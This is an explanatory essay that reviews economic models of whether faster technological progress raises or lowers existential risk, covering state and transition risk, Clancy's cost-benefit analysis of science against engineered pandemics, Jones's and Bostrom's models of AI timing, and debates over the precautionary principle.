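A virology laboratory adds to the danger of a pandemic every year it operates, but its work may also bring forward a vaccine that reduces that danger. Whether faster research makes civilisation safer depends on how such effects add up over centuries, and economists have built models to work this out.

Their models distinguish state risk from transition risk. State risk lasts as long as the world stays at a given level of technology. Nuclear arsenals create state risk because each year they exist brings another chance of war. Transition risk comes once, when people develop or first try a technology. The first atomic bomb test carried a transition risk because any chance of igniting the atmosphere was over within seconds. Faster progress shortens exposure to state risk, but it does not remove transition risks, and haste may make them worse.

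### Less time at each level

The basic model in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper of December 2024 contains only state risk. The hazard rate δ depends on the level of technology, A, which keeps rising. A given level may let people both engineer germs and make vaccines against them, and δ reflects the balance. The chance of survival is still S = exp(−∫ δ dt), and the integral over all future time is the cumulative risk, X.

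People pass through each level of technology only once, so we can also add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

X = ∫ δ(A) dt = ∫ δ(A)/v(A) dA

Here v(A) is the speed of progress at level A, and 1/v(A) is the time people spend there. If progress is twice as fast at every level, people spend half as long at each one, and X halves.

Suppose that at the present speed the hazard will be 0.1 per cent a year for 100 years, then 0.5 per cent a year for another 100, and zero after that.

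- At the present speed, X is 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6, and the chance of long-run survival is 55 per cent.
- At double speed, each period lasts 50 years. X is 0.3, and the chance is 74 per cent.
- If technology freezes at the first level, the hazard stays at 0.1 per cent a year for ever, and the chance of survival tends to zero.

The faster society would look reckless for a long time, because it has a 74 per cent chance of lasting the first 100 years, while the slower one has a 90 per cent chance. But by then the faster society is safe, and the slower one is just entering its most dangerous century. The frozen society does even better at first, and its chance of survival takes 600 years to fall to 55 per cent. In slides for a conference in January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down. In this model, people who care most about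 the distant future should want faster progress, although they are usually the ones who call for caution.

The result holds only if the acceleration also brings forward everything that comes after it. A research boom followed by an equal slump could bring the dangerous period forward by ten years without ending it any earlier. In the example, that would raise X to 0.64 and lower the chance of survival to 53 per cent.

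It also requires X to be finite. If X is infinite, a permanent acceleration can sometimes make survival possible, but a temporary one can't. Suppose the hazard each year is 1 per cent divided by the technology level. If the level in successive years is 1, 2, 3 and so on, the hazards add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … per cent, which grows without limit. If the level is instead the square of the year number (1, 4, 9 and so on), they add up to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … per cent, which never exceeds 1.65 per cent.

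### Why the danger might pass

In the example, the hazard falls to zero after 200 years only because we assumed it would. The astronomer Carl Sagan popularized the idea that we are living in a time of perils, a temporary period of high hazard that ends if humanity survives it. Trammell and Aschenbrenner admit that their basic model gives no reason to believe that we are in one. If technology has made the world more dangerous so far, people who want to speed it up are relying on a "blind hope" that the trend will reverse.

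Their second model offers a reason, which is that richer societies buy more safety. Each year, a planner decides what share, x, of possible consumption people will enjoy. The rest is the price of safety, which might mean paying for disease monitoring or banning risky methods of production. The hazard rate is

δ = cA<sup>α</sup>x<sup>β</sup>

where c is a constant, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard, and β measures how strongly sacrifices lower it. Take α = 1 and β = 2, the values in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation. When technology doubles, possible consumption doubles and so does the hazard. If people then give up half of what they could consume, they are as well off as before, and the hazard is a quarter of what it would have been, or half its old level. This works only if β is greater than α. Otherwise people could not reduce the hazard without becoming poorer.

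Whether the planner chooses enough safety depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Someone who already has plenty gains little from another holiday but would lose everything by dying. If γ is greater than one, this effect is strong enough that the hazard falls towards zero and X is finite. At γ = 1.5, for example, the hazard eventually halves each time consumption quadruples. If γ is one or less, the hazard falls too slowly or not at all, and catastrophe is certain.

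The hazard therefore rises while people are poor and falls once they are rich. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, by analogy with the theory that pollution first rises and then falls as a country develops. Faster growth helps because people reach the safe, rich period sooner and because the prospect of a better future gives the planner a reason to protect it now.

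In the simulation, technology grows by 2 per cent a year and the hazard today is 0.1 per cent a year. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, and the chance of long-run survival is about 65 per cent. A sudden leap forward of ten years would raise that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points. After the peak, the hazard falls slowly, and the formulas imply that it eventually takes about 170 years to halve. These results are not forecasts, because Trammell and Aschenbrenner took today's hazard from a well-known number in the economics of climate change and chose the date of the peak partly to make the graph clear.

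The second model does not support leaving technology unregulated. Bans are one way people in the model reduce risk, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner say growth lowers risk largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe".

### Ten trials at 5 per cent

The case for speed is much weaker for transition risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare their model with one that the economist Charles Jones published in 2016, in which each new technology brings benefits and a fixed chance of killing everyone, as in Russian roulette.

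Suppose there are ten such trials, each with a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe. The chance of surviving all ten is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 60 per cent, whether people run them in a week or over a thousand years. If they stop after three, it is about 86 per cent. In Jones's model, people whose γ is above one eventually stop, because they become so well off that another improvement is no longer worth the risk of another trial.

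More generally, suppose the hazard rate is proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. In Jones's model ζ = 1, so doubling the speed doubles the hazard rate but halves the time spent exposed to it, and the total risk stays the same. Faster progress lowers the total risk if ζ is less than one and raises it if ζ is greater than one. The latter seems likely wherever people learn from one experiment how to do the next one safely, because if they run both at once, they can't apply what they learn from the first to the second.

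Safety policy complicates this. If ten risky experiments take place in the same year, people have more reason to take precautions that year, and some precautions, such as testing waste water for new germs, cover all ten at once. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that speed can then lower the total risk even when ζ is somewhat above one. But they accept that many precautions don't work like this, since each laboratory needs its own safety equipment, and they do not claim to have studied transition risk thoroughly.

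If all risk is transition risk, stopping altogether is "the safest path of all". A society that slows down but never stops will still run every dangerous experiment, only later. Slowing down and stopping can therefore have opposite effects on total risk, so an argument against one may not apply to the other.

### The speed that minimises risk

In December 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner published a new version of the paper. In the 2024 version, they mainly examined whether an acceleration would raise or lower the total risk, and they dealt with transition risk separately near the end. In the new version, they look for the speed that minimizes the total risk, and they conclude in the abstract that this speed "is typically positive and may easily be high". Up to that speed, faster progress doesn't require trading survival for prosperity.

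Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that when the hazard rises more than in proportion to the rate of experiments, the best speed may be finite rather than as fast as possible. They add that it is above zero as long as there is any state risk. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business newsletter, reproduces the passage.

Suppose the remaining progress would take 100 years at the present speed, and the state hazard is 0.1 per cent a year. The transition hazard is also 0.1 per cent a year at the present speed, but it rises with the square of the speed.

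- At the present speed, the state risk is 0.1 and the transition risk is 0.1, which makes 0.2.
- At double speed, the journey takes 50 years. The state risk falls to 0.05 but the transition risk rises to 0.2, which makes 0.25.
- At half speed, it takes 200 years. The state risk is 0.2 and the transition risk is 0.05, which also makes 0.25.

The present speed happens to be the best. The best speed would double if the state hazard were four times as high, and fall to a tenth if the hazard were a hundredth as high. It would reach zero only if no state risk remained. So the claim that the best speed is "positive" is compatible with progress far slower than today's.

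*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a January 2026 version as separating risk that builds up with time from risk that builds up with progress. Other recent work, including *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), has applied the same distinction to artificial intelligence.

### When danger and protection move at different speeds

Doubling the speed of progress helped in the first example because both the dangerous technologies and the technologies that ended the danger came sooner. In practice, some protections may not come sooner when research speeds up. A treaty can take decades to negotiate however fast laboratories work, and vaccine trials are also slow.

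In an extreme case from Trammell and Aschenbrenner, the hazard is the product of a danger that grows with technology and a protective factor that shrinks in inverse proportion to the square of time. If the danger grows with the square root of time and the hazard starts at 1 per cent a year, X is 0.02 and the chance of survival is 98 per cent. If faster research makes the danger grow with time to the power of 1.5, the hazard still falls every year, but so slowly that X is infinite and the chance of survival is zero.

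The same effect is smaller with the numbers from the first example. At the present speed, the dangerous period still begins in year 100 and ends in year 200, but now either date can change without the other.

| Change | Years at 0.1% | Years at 0.5% | X | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 100 | 100 | 0.60 | 55% |
| Everything twice as fast | 50 | 50 | 0.30 | 74% |
| Only the danger 50 years sooner | 50 | 150 | 0.80 | 45% |
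| Only the danger 50 years later | 150 | 50 | 0.40 | 67% |
| Only the protection 50 years sooner | 100 | 50 | 0.35 | 70% |

Bringing forward only the danger is worse than doing nothing. Delaying only the danger is almost as good as bringing forward the protection, and either gives most of the benefit of doubling the speed of everything. Nobody has ever accelerated all of science evenly. Money, talent and public interest go to some fields and not others, so whether a real acceleration resembles the second row or the third depends on which fields receive them.

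Wealth could help direct inventors toward safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes two earlier models, by Jones and by Aschenbrenner, in which inventors can choose between ordinary technology and safety technology. In Aschenbrenner's model, a bigger economy can be more dangerous in any given year, but growing faster may still be worthwhile because large numbers of inventors turn to safety sooner, provided someone pays them to do it.

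### Planners who plan badly

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that the planner chooses the best policy by the planner's own values. The planner may care little about people who will live centuries from now, but will always make sacrifices for safety when they seem worthwhile by those values. They argue that a slowdown would make long-run survival more likely only if policy failed badly enough, and for long enough, to outweigh the benefit of becoming rich sooner.

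Their own appendix contains some evidence that policy does fail badly. It uses an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that spending $400 billion well over a decade would cut the chance of existential catastrophe in that decade from 1.85 per cent by at least 0.1 percentage points. The world could therefore remove more than a twentieth of the risk for less than a thousandth of its consumption. The 1.85 per cent is based on educated guesses, and the estimated effect of the spending is not much firmer. But even if the true effect were ten times smaller, it would be several times what the same share of consumption achieves in the simulation.

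This is also a problem for the Kuznets curve argument, in which we are in danger today because we are not yet rich enough to pay for safety. If safety is that cheap, poverty can hardly be the reason we lack it, and getting richer may not reduce the danger much.

Rivalry could be a better explanation than poverty. The United States and the Soviet Union built tens of thousands of nuclear warheads because each feared the other, not because they were too poor to do anything else, and growing richer made the warheads easier to afford. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a model of competition to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most things people can. In the model, the danger depends on the technology and also on market structure and institutions, which affect how developers divide their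 resources between speed and safety.

Wealth has sometimes brought safety despite rivalry. Rich countries have cleaner air and safer factories than they did a century ago, although their companies compete fiercely. But a small chance of human extinction differs from dirty air because people can't see or smell it, and when one government reduces it, most of the benefit goes to others.

### Thorstad's objection

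The philosopher David Thorstad argues that writers on existential risk have mostly assumed the time of perils without showing that it exists. Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that this assumption has been "defended surprisingly little, for its importance". The assumption matters because many of these writers think the present danger is high, and if it stays high, humanity has no long future to protect.

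The assumption is demanding. To have a 90 per cent chance of lasting another million years, humanity would need an average hazard of about one in ten million a year, one ten-thousandth of the present hazard in the simulation. Cutting today's risk by 99 per cent would be a great achievement, but humanity would still have almost no chance of lasting that long.

According to *Summary*, an online digest of one of his papers, Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils. He objects to Aschenbrenner's 2020 version, in which consumption creates the risk, so a society could make itself safer by consuming less. But the most worrying dangers, such as engineered germs, plausibly come from new technology, and people would still know how to engineer germs if they consumed less.

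Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe that their newer model avoids this criticism, because technology now raises the hazard directly and people spend money to reduce it. This answers the objection as Thorstad put it, but the model still assumes that β is greater than α, so that safety measures can outpace the dangers that technology creates. They impose this condition because survival would otherwise require consumption to fall to zero. This shows that a long future depends on the condition, but it is not evidence that the condition is true. The condition would be false for a technology that nobody could defend against, however much they spent.

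If Thorstad's doubts are right, the case for speed mostly disappears. Suppose the hazard rises to 0.5 per cent a year after 100 years, as before, but then stays there. Catastrophe is then certain to happen eventually, but people's choices still affect when. A society that continues to progress would last about 280 years on average, compared with 1,000 years for one that stops while the hazard is at its first level. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that when catastrophe is unavoidable, an acceleration can bring it closer.

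### What remains after stopping

Whether stopping is safe depends on how much hazard would remain and whether it would keep falling. In the ten-trial example, stopping after three trials leaves a state hazard of 0.1 per cent a year, which the other seven would have removed. Those seven trials carry a cumulative risk of about 0.36, and the remaining hazard would take about 360 years to add up to the same amount. Stopping is therefore safer over the next 300 years but more dangerous over the next 1,000. If the remaining hazard were one in a million a year, stopping would be safer for about 360,000 years.

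In a forum discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, one commenter compares the future to a mountain of risk. If we are still near the bottom and the peak is high enough, staying where we are might be better than hurrying over the top. The formulas imply that a society that stays at the bottom is eventually doomed, and Deutsch would agree, but that could take longer than our species has existed.

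The formulas also assume that the hazard stays constant when technology does. In the basic model, "technology" covers everything that affects the hazard, so stopping it also stops progress on vaccines and on ways of keeping the peace. A real ban would be much narrower. Governments that had halted dangerous research could still sign treaties, repair their laboratories and stockpile medicines. If the hazard started at 0.1 per cent a year and this work halved it every century, the society that stopped would have an 82 per cent chance of surviving for ever. The society in the first example that moved at double speed had a 74 per cent chance.

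Some recent models of AI include this kind of learning. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a pause suspends the transition risk, while the state risk continues but falls as safety research progresses. In Gan's starting scenario, developing AI at full speed has a 75 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, with state and transition risk contributing equally. Halving the speed without learning anything in the extra time would raise that to about 88 per cent. But if developers first spent their computing power on safety research and then followed the original path, the chance could fall to 8 per cent. These numbers are based on one group's judgments, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk.

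*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that delaying superintelligent AI by a year might make the world safer, but that delaying it by centuries probably wouldn't. Over centuries, safety research would bring smaller and smaller gains, and somebody might develop another dangerous technology, such as self-replicating nanotechnology.

Refusing a single experiment differs from both of these because everything else continues. Skipping one of the ten trials raises the chance of survival from 60 to 63 per cent. The danger of stagnation is a reason to run the tenth trial only if that trial would remove more risk than it adds.

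## Do the benefits of science outweigh its catastrophic risks?

People might reasonably accept some extra danger in return for the health and wealth that science brings, so the speed of progress with the lowest total risk is not necessarily the best one. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024) measures the benefits and dangers in the same units. Matt Clancy, a research fellow at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, imagines a philanthropist who pays for reforms that make research more productive. New medicines arrive sooner, but so does the ability to engineer viruses far deadlier than any in nature. If enough people die as a result, the philanthropist has done more harm than good.

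### A year without science

Clancy illustrates the calculation with a parent whose child will be born just as small groups become able to make such viruses. From then on, everyone has an extra chance, d, of dying each year. The parent can't prevent this, but could delay it for a year by pausing science.

If science continues, the child lives through one more year of danger. A child who dies will have no children, so the expected cost is 2d lifetimes. The benefits go to the grandchild, because discoveries take decades to spread:

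- The grandchild's income is 0.25 per cent higher. Clancy assumes that welfare rises with the logarithm of income and that a year of healthy life is worth two units, so this improves the grandchild's life by 0.125 per cent.
- The grandchild lives longer. World life expectancy was 72.8 years in 2019 and had been rising by about a third of a year annually. Clancy credits science with 56 per cent of the rise, or 0.19 years, which adds 0.26 per cent to a lifetime.

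Together, the benefits come to about 0.39 per cent of a lifetime. The parent should let science continue if d is less than half of that, or roughly 0.2 per cent a year.

The full model compares the welfare of everyone, now and in the future, with and without a one-year pause. Clancy allows 20 years for a discovery to become a technology and another 54 for it to reach the average person, whereas a virus could spread around the world in weeks. He also gives later benefits less weight, because he assumes a 2 per cent chance each year that the world changes so much, perhaps because of AI, that past trends are no longer a guide.

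Clancy compares a dollar spent on science with a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If science creates no new danger, the dollar spent on science does 331 times as much good in a simple version of the model, and about 70 times as much in a version with more realistic assumptions about health. The simple version assumes that a year of medical progress permanently raises population growth. In the more realistic version, which he prefers, the gains shrink as people approach a maximum age of 120.

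Leaving extinction aside, science remains worthwhile as long as the new danger kills less than about 0.15 per cent of people a year in the simple version, or 0.13 per cent in the realistic one. An annual death rate of 0.15 per cent is about one and a half times that of COVID-19 in 2021.

### What the forecasters expect

Clancy relies on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which finished in November 2022, to estimate the size of the danger. About half of its 170 participants were superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events over shorter periods, and the others were experts in relevant subjects. They made forecasts alone, discussed them within their own group, and then tried to persuade members of the other group. The organisers offered prizes for accuracy on questions whose answers would be known by 2030, and for predicting what other participants would say.

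The two groups still disagreed at the end. The median superforecaster gave a 4 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1 per cent of humanity within a five-year period by 2100, while the median biosecurity expert gave 10.25 per cent. In a later survey, the corresponding figures for human extinction from an engineered pathogen by 2100 were 0.01 per cent and 1 per cent.

Clancy turns these answers into annual risks, assuming the dangerous period begins in about 2038. By his estimate, the experts expect about 20 times as many extra deaths a year as the superforecasters do, and a chance of extinction about 140 times as high. Even the extra death rate the experts expect, 0.0385 per cent a year, is far below the break-even rate.

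These estimates involve a lot of guesswork. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, and Clancy had to assume, for example, that a pandemic killing between 1 and 10 per cent of people would kill 2 per cent on average. He writes mainly about terrorism, but the question covered any deaths from an engineered pathogen, so the forecasts also include laboratory accidents. They don't show how much of the risk comes from terrorism and how much from accidents.

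### How much is the future worth?

Extinction changes the result because it would destroy everything people might have enjoyed later, including benefits unrelated to science. Clancy measures this loss in years of present welfare, each equal to the welfare of everyone alive today over one year.

On the superforecasters' figures, his realistic model implies that the benefits of a year of science, minus the ordinary deaths, are worth about 11 days of present welfare. Bringing the danger forward by a year adds a one in 625,000 chance of extinction. If the future is worth N years of present welfare, the expected loss is N/625,000 years, which equals the 11-day benefit when N is about 19,000. On the experts' figures, the benefits are worth about 8 days and the added chance of extinction is one in 4,375, so the break-even value of N is only 95.

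| | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extra deaths per year | 0.0021% of people | 0.0385% of people |
| Extra chance of extinction per year | 1 in 625,000 | 1 in 4,375 |
| Return to science without extinction, simple model | 326 times | 239 times |
| Return to science without extinction, realistic model | 68 times | 48 times |
| Pause if the future is worth more than, simple model | 91,000 years | 472 years |
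| Pause if the future is worth more than, realistic model | 19,000 years | 95 years |

Most people probably hope that civilisation has more than 95 good years left, so if they accept the experts' figures, they have a strong reason to prefer the pause. There is more room for disagreement with the superforecasters' figures. Clancy mentions that the economist Tyler Cowen expects around ten billion people to live on Earth for centuries, but not for 50,000 years. If those people were ten times as rich as we are, each year would be worth about 2.2 of ours, and fewer than 10,000 years would be enough to favour a pause.

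Discounting can make the future worth much less. The future is worth 19,000 years if we discount future welfare by about 0.05 per cent a year, but only 95 years if we discount it by 1.4 per cent. American government guidance from 2023 recommended rates as low as 1.1 per cent for the most distant effects. At that rate, the future would be worth more than 95 years but far less than 19,000.

### Choosing between the forecasts

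Clancy thinks there is a three in four chance that the superforecasters are nearer the truth, for three reasons:

- Participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts tended to expect less danger. The top fifth of superforecasters on this measure put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4 per cent, and the bottom fifth put it at 7 per cent.
- Some participants seem to be pessimistic about everything. The third who worried most about AI gave a 0.14 per cent chance of a natural catastrophe, such as an asteroid impact, killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. The third who worried least gave 0.01 per cent. Clancy suspects that pessimists are more likely to become experts on catastrophe.
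- In a 2014 report, experts gave probabilities for biological attacks by various groups between 2013 and 2022. Added together, these implied between 1.2 and 5.4 attacks, and apparently there was one.

These are reasonable grounds for leaning towards the superforecasters, but weak grounds for dismissing the experts. Forecasters can know what other people believe without knowing whether those people are right. A count of small attacks also provides little evidence about the chance of extinction. Several of the tournament's questions depended on how AI would develop, but the tournament ended in the month ChatGPT appeared.

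### Just in time, or too late

A pause helps only if it delays the danger. In what Clancy calls the "just in time" case, the danger will begin next year unless science pauses now. In the simple model, this assumption lowers the return on science only slightly, from 239 times the benchmark to 227, using the experts' figures and leaving out extinction.

In the "too late" case, the necessary discoveries have already been published, and better AI will eventually let dangerous people use them. Pausing science then gives up its benefits without delaying the danger. With the experts' figures, the return is 305, and it stays positive however high the risk is, unless everyone is certain to die. Clancy puts the chance that it is already too late at one half if the experts are right about the danger. But even if it is too late to prevent one kind of engineered virus, later research could make a different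 and worse one possible.

Faster science could also end the danger sooner. After COVID-19 began, roughly 5 per cent of new scientific papers were about the disease, which suggests that researchers can change direction quickly. Clancy infers that the tournament's experts expected the annual chance of an engineered pandemic to fall from 0.41 per cent between 2030 and 2050 to 0.13 per cent later in the century. He gives even odds that faster science would shorten the dangerous period enough to reduce the total risk.

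Clancy multiplies these judgments to get about a 6 per cent chance that faster science isn't worth the risk of extinction: 25 per cent that the experts are right, times one half that it isn't too late, times one half that faster science can't get us to safety sooner. But 6 per cent of the experts' risk is still one in 70,000. If the benefits are worth 11 days, that risk would favour a pause if the future is worth more than about 2,000 years, unless faster science prevented enough extinctions in the other cases. Clancy declines to do this second calculation because he distrusts models so far from historical experience. He recommends treating faster science and lower risk as separate goals and funding both.

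### Richer lives and longer ones

Artificial intelligence could bring much larger gains than an ordinary year of science. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10 per cent a year but adds a 1 per cent chance of human extinction for each year people use it. As in Jones's earlier Russian-roulette model, people can stop at any time.

People should continue scientific research as long as the growth it brings is worth more than the lives it puts at risk. A year of life in the United States is worth around $250,000, or six times what an average person consumes in a year. A 1 per cent risk of death is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption, so research that carries this risk is worthwhile if it raises consumption by 10 per cent. As people get richer, they have more to lose and less need of extra money, and they should stop such research when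 a year of life is worth ten times their annual consumption.

When they should stop depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, they should continue for 40 years, until consumption is 55 times as high, and accept a 33 per cent chance of extinction along the way. If γ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up by 57 per cent and a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2 per cent instead of 1 per cent, they should never start in either case.

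Jones also considers a single gamble, taken once, and calculates the highest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is above 1, there is a limit to how much consumption can raise welfare. At γ = 3, even infinite wealth does not justify a 3 per cent risk. Longer life is different because extra years don't lose value the way extra consumption does. Jones assumes that people discount the future by 1 per cent a year, on top of an annual death rate of 1 per cent. Halving the death rate cuts the total from 2 to 1.5 per cent, which makes a life worth a third more. That alone justifies a risk of up to 25 per cent.

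Clancy's results depend less on γ because he considers only small changes in income. He values a year of life at twice annual income, which is much lower than Jones's value. But valuing a year at six times income instead of two in the parent's calculation would lower the break-even death rate only from about 0.2 to 0.15 per cent, because most of the benefit there comes from better health, which is measured in the same units as the deaths.

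Giving the future more weight can make the risk from AI more or less acceptable. If AI brings only wealth, people who care more about the future should accept less risk. If it also lengthens lives, they may accept more, because every later generation benefits too. Jones imagines a world where the same number of people are born each year but live twice as long, so twice as many are alive at any time. Someone who simply adds up welfare would accept up to a 50 per cent chance of extinction to reach that world.

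That comparison assumes the choice is now or never. Suppose humanity could last 10,000 years, and waiting 50 years would make the technology safe. Going ahead now would gain only 50 years of longer lives, so the highest acceptable risk would fall from 50 per cent to 0.25 per cent. Jones acknowledges that it may be best to wait while the risk can still be reduced. Tom Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* includes the option to pause, and a correction in August 2025 found that pausing is best in some cases.

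### Counting only people alive today

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, assumes for the sake of argument that only existing people count, which gives future generations no weight. He compares developing superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal", where the condition is ageing and ordinary disease. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 445*, quotes him as writing that one could say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

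Suppose that people have an average of 40 years left to live, and that superintelligence would either kill them at once or give them 400. Building it would raise their life expectancy as long as the risk of death was below 90 per cent. Accepting a high risk is often still worthwhile in Bostrom's models, which also account for safety research and quality of life. In many of them, the best plan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth" (quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, 2026), which means developing the capability quickly and then pausing briefly before using it fully.

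The mathematician Olle Häggström, replying in *full speed ahead*, calls this kind of case for speeding up AI abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. Life expectancy also leaves out things that existing people care about, such as whether their children will outlive them. Judged by life expectancy alone, a drug that killed nine people in ten and gave the tenth 400 years would be no worse than no drug.

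In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom says he had planned to consider the risk to humanity's future as well, but left it out because the paper was already too long. He does not claim that only existing people matter. Counting possible future lives, which he estimated in 2013 at 10<sup>16</sup> or more, would give a very different answer.

His argument also doesn't carry over easily to ordinary science. In Clancy's model, the danger arrives in about 15 years and the benefits in 74, so someone who counted only people alive today would leave out most of the benefits but still count much of the danger.

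Large sacrifices for safety can be justified even if only existing people count. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life. At that value, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head. If half of a 1 per cent extinction risk is avoidable, and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that half, the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years. Across ten million simulations with other assumptions, the best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP.

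The best amount to spend was zero in a third of the simulations, usually because the risk was low or money did little to reduce it. Nobody has good evidence on how much risk the money would remove. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* points out that people who work on AI risk often accuse one another of making it worse.

### A small chance of an enormous loss

If future people do count, the most speculative possibilities can determine whether the benefits of science outweigh its risks. Clancy considers a one in a trillion chance that humanity will settle the galaxy, with a billion times today's population living for a billion years or more. That chance adds at least a million years of present welfare to the expected value of the future. Even on the superforecasters' figures, the expected harm from a year of science would then be about 50 times the expected benefit.

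But if the chance were one in a quadrillion, it would add only about 1,000 years, too little on its own to justify a pause. No evidence could show which of these chances is closer to the truth. Faster science might also make settling the galaxy more likely, and a tiny increase in that chance could reverse the answer again.

Ignoring all small probabilities isn't a good solution either. Taking a one in 625,000 chance of extinction 10,000 times gives a total risk of about 1.6 per cent, so anyone could make a large danger look negligible by dividing it into enough parts. A better reason to set some possibilities aside is that nobody has any evidence for their estimated probability, which applies to the galaxy but less to engineered viruses.

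These calculations are more useful for judging particular experiments, where the benefit may be small and the danger unusually high. Clancy estimates the value of average science, and he says in a footnote that gain-of-function research may be an exception to his advice to set the risks aside. Suppose an experiment provides a millionth of the benefit of a year of science, or about one second of present welfare. Even if the future is worth only 95 years of present welfare, the experiment isn't worth doing if its chance of causing extinction is above about one in three billion.

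## What does precaution require?

Clancy and Jones needed probabilities to weigh the benefits of science against catastrophe, but people often have no probabilities they trust for untried technologies. The precautionary principle is a family of rules for deciding without them. It began in German environmental policy in the 1970s, and by 2003 versions of it appeared in at least fourteen international documents. These versions differ so much that people who argue about the precautionary principle may be arguing about different rules.

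### Weak and strong forms

In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) sets out the main versions of the principle. The best-known weak form comes from the Rio Declaration of 1992. Where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation, though they may still decide that a measure costs too much. Most people already reason this way when they buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will catch fire.

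A group of scientists, officials, lawyers and activists issued the standard strong form of the precautionary principle, the Wingspread Declaration, in 1998. It calls for precautions when an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has established cause and effect scientifically, and says that "the proponent of the activity, rather than the public" should bear the burden of proof. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature had been blunter in 1982, saying that activities "should not proceed" when people don't fully understand their possible harms.

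In an article for the Cato Institute, Sunstein points out that the strong form reverses the burden of proof and covers threats that are neither serious nor irreversible. The weak form allows a government to restrict a virus experiment before anyone proves it dangerous, while the strong form requires the government to restrict it until the researchers prove it safe.

### Does the strong form forbid everything?

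Sunstein rejects the strong form of the precautionary principle because it "leads in no direction at all". Every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. A ban on virus research prevents leaks but may leave people without a vaccine. If every step that might cause harm had to wait for proof of safety, the rule would block both the research and the ban.

He thinks people believe the principle guides them because they notice only some of the risks. They give losses more weight than gains, and they assume that nature is benign. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, such as plane crashes, and overlook others, such as heat waves. They also neglect probabilities and the side effects of regulation.

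Defenders reply that nobody has to apply the rule so mechanically. Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, says that shifting the burden of proof makes companies study their products before anyone gets hurt, but doesn't require them to eliminate all risk. The philosopher Rupert Read, in *How to think responsibly about the climate crisis, via precautionary reasoning*, argues that staying at home for fear of traffic isn't cautious, because someone who never went out would become ill from lack of exercise. He concludes that we have to ask what is cautious on balance. This is close to what Sunstein wants, although Read doubts that people can strike the balance by calculation.

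The strong form isn't paralysing if the burden of proof falls only on people who want to do something new. Criminal courts similarly acquit unless the prosecution proves its case, although letting a guilty person go is also risky. But courts have a reason for favouring the defendant, and the strong form needs one for favouring the existing situation. Irreversibility provides a reason in the case of experiments that could kill everyone, because a government can lift a mistaken ban later. It is a much weaker reason for holding back a new pesticide that farmers could stop using next year.

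### Precaution as a reason to innovate

Deutsch takes the precautionary principle to mean avoiding everything not known to be safe. He concedes that nobody seriously proposes this as a universal policy, but thinks its assumptions often affect people's plans.

David Deutsch's main argument against the precautionary principle in *The Beginning of Infinity* is that caution itself favours innovation. Past civilisations that failed were poor, and their explanations of the world were full of mistakes. Caution about innovation would not have helped them, because they were already in danger from what they didn't know. People in a medieval town that avoided every new idea would still have caught the plague. We can't be sure that our own knowledge has no such gaps, so a cautious person should choose innovation, which would have helped those civilisations.

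*Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019), Alan Forrester's post on the blog Conjectures and Refutations, adds that there is no limit to how big a mistake can be. If there were, we would know that any decision bigger than the limit was right, and we never know that a decision is right.

This is a good reply to anyone who assumes that the present is safe. But a physicist's belief that an experiment is harmless is fallible too, and a mistake there could be just as large. The history Deutsch cites also comes from a time when failures were local. If a new way of farming ruined one valley, people in other valleys survived and could learn from it. Innovation was a good policy for humanity partly because no single innovation could destroy everyone.

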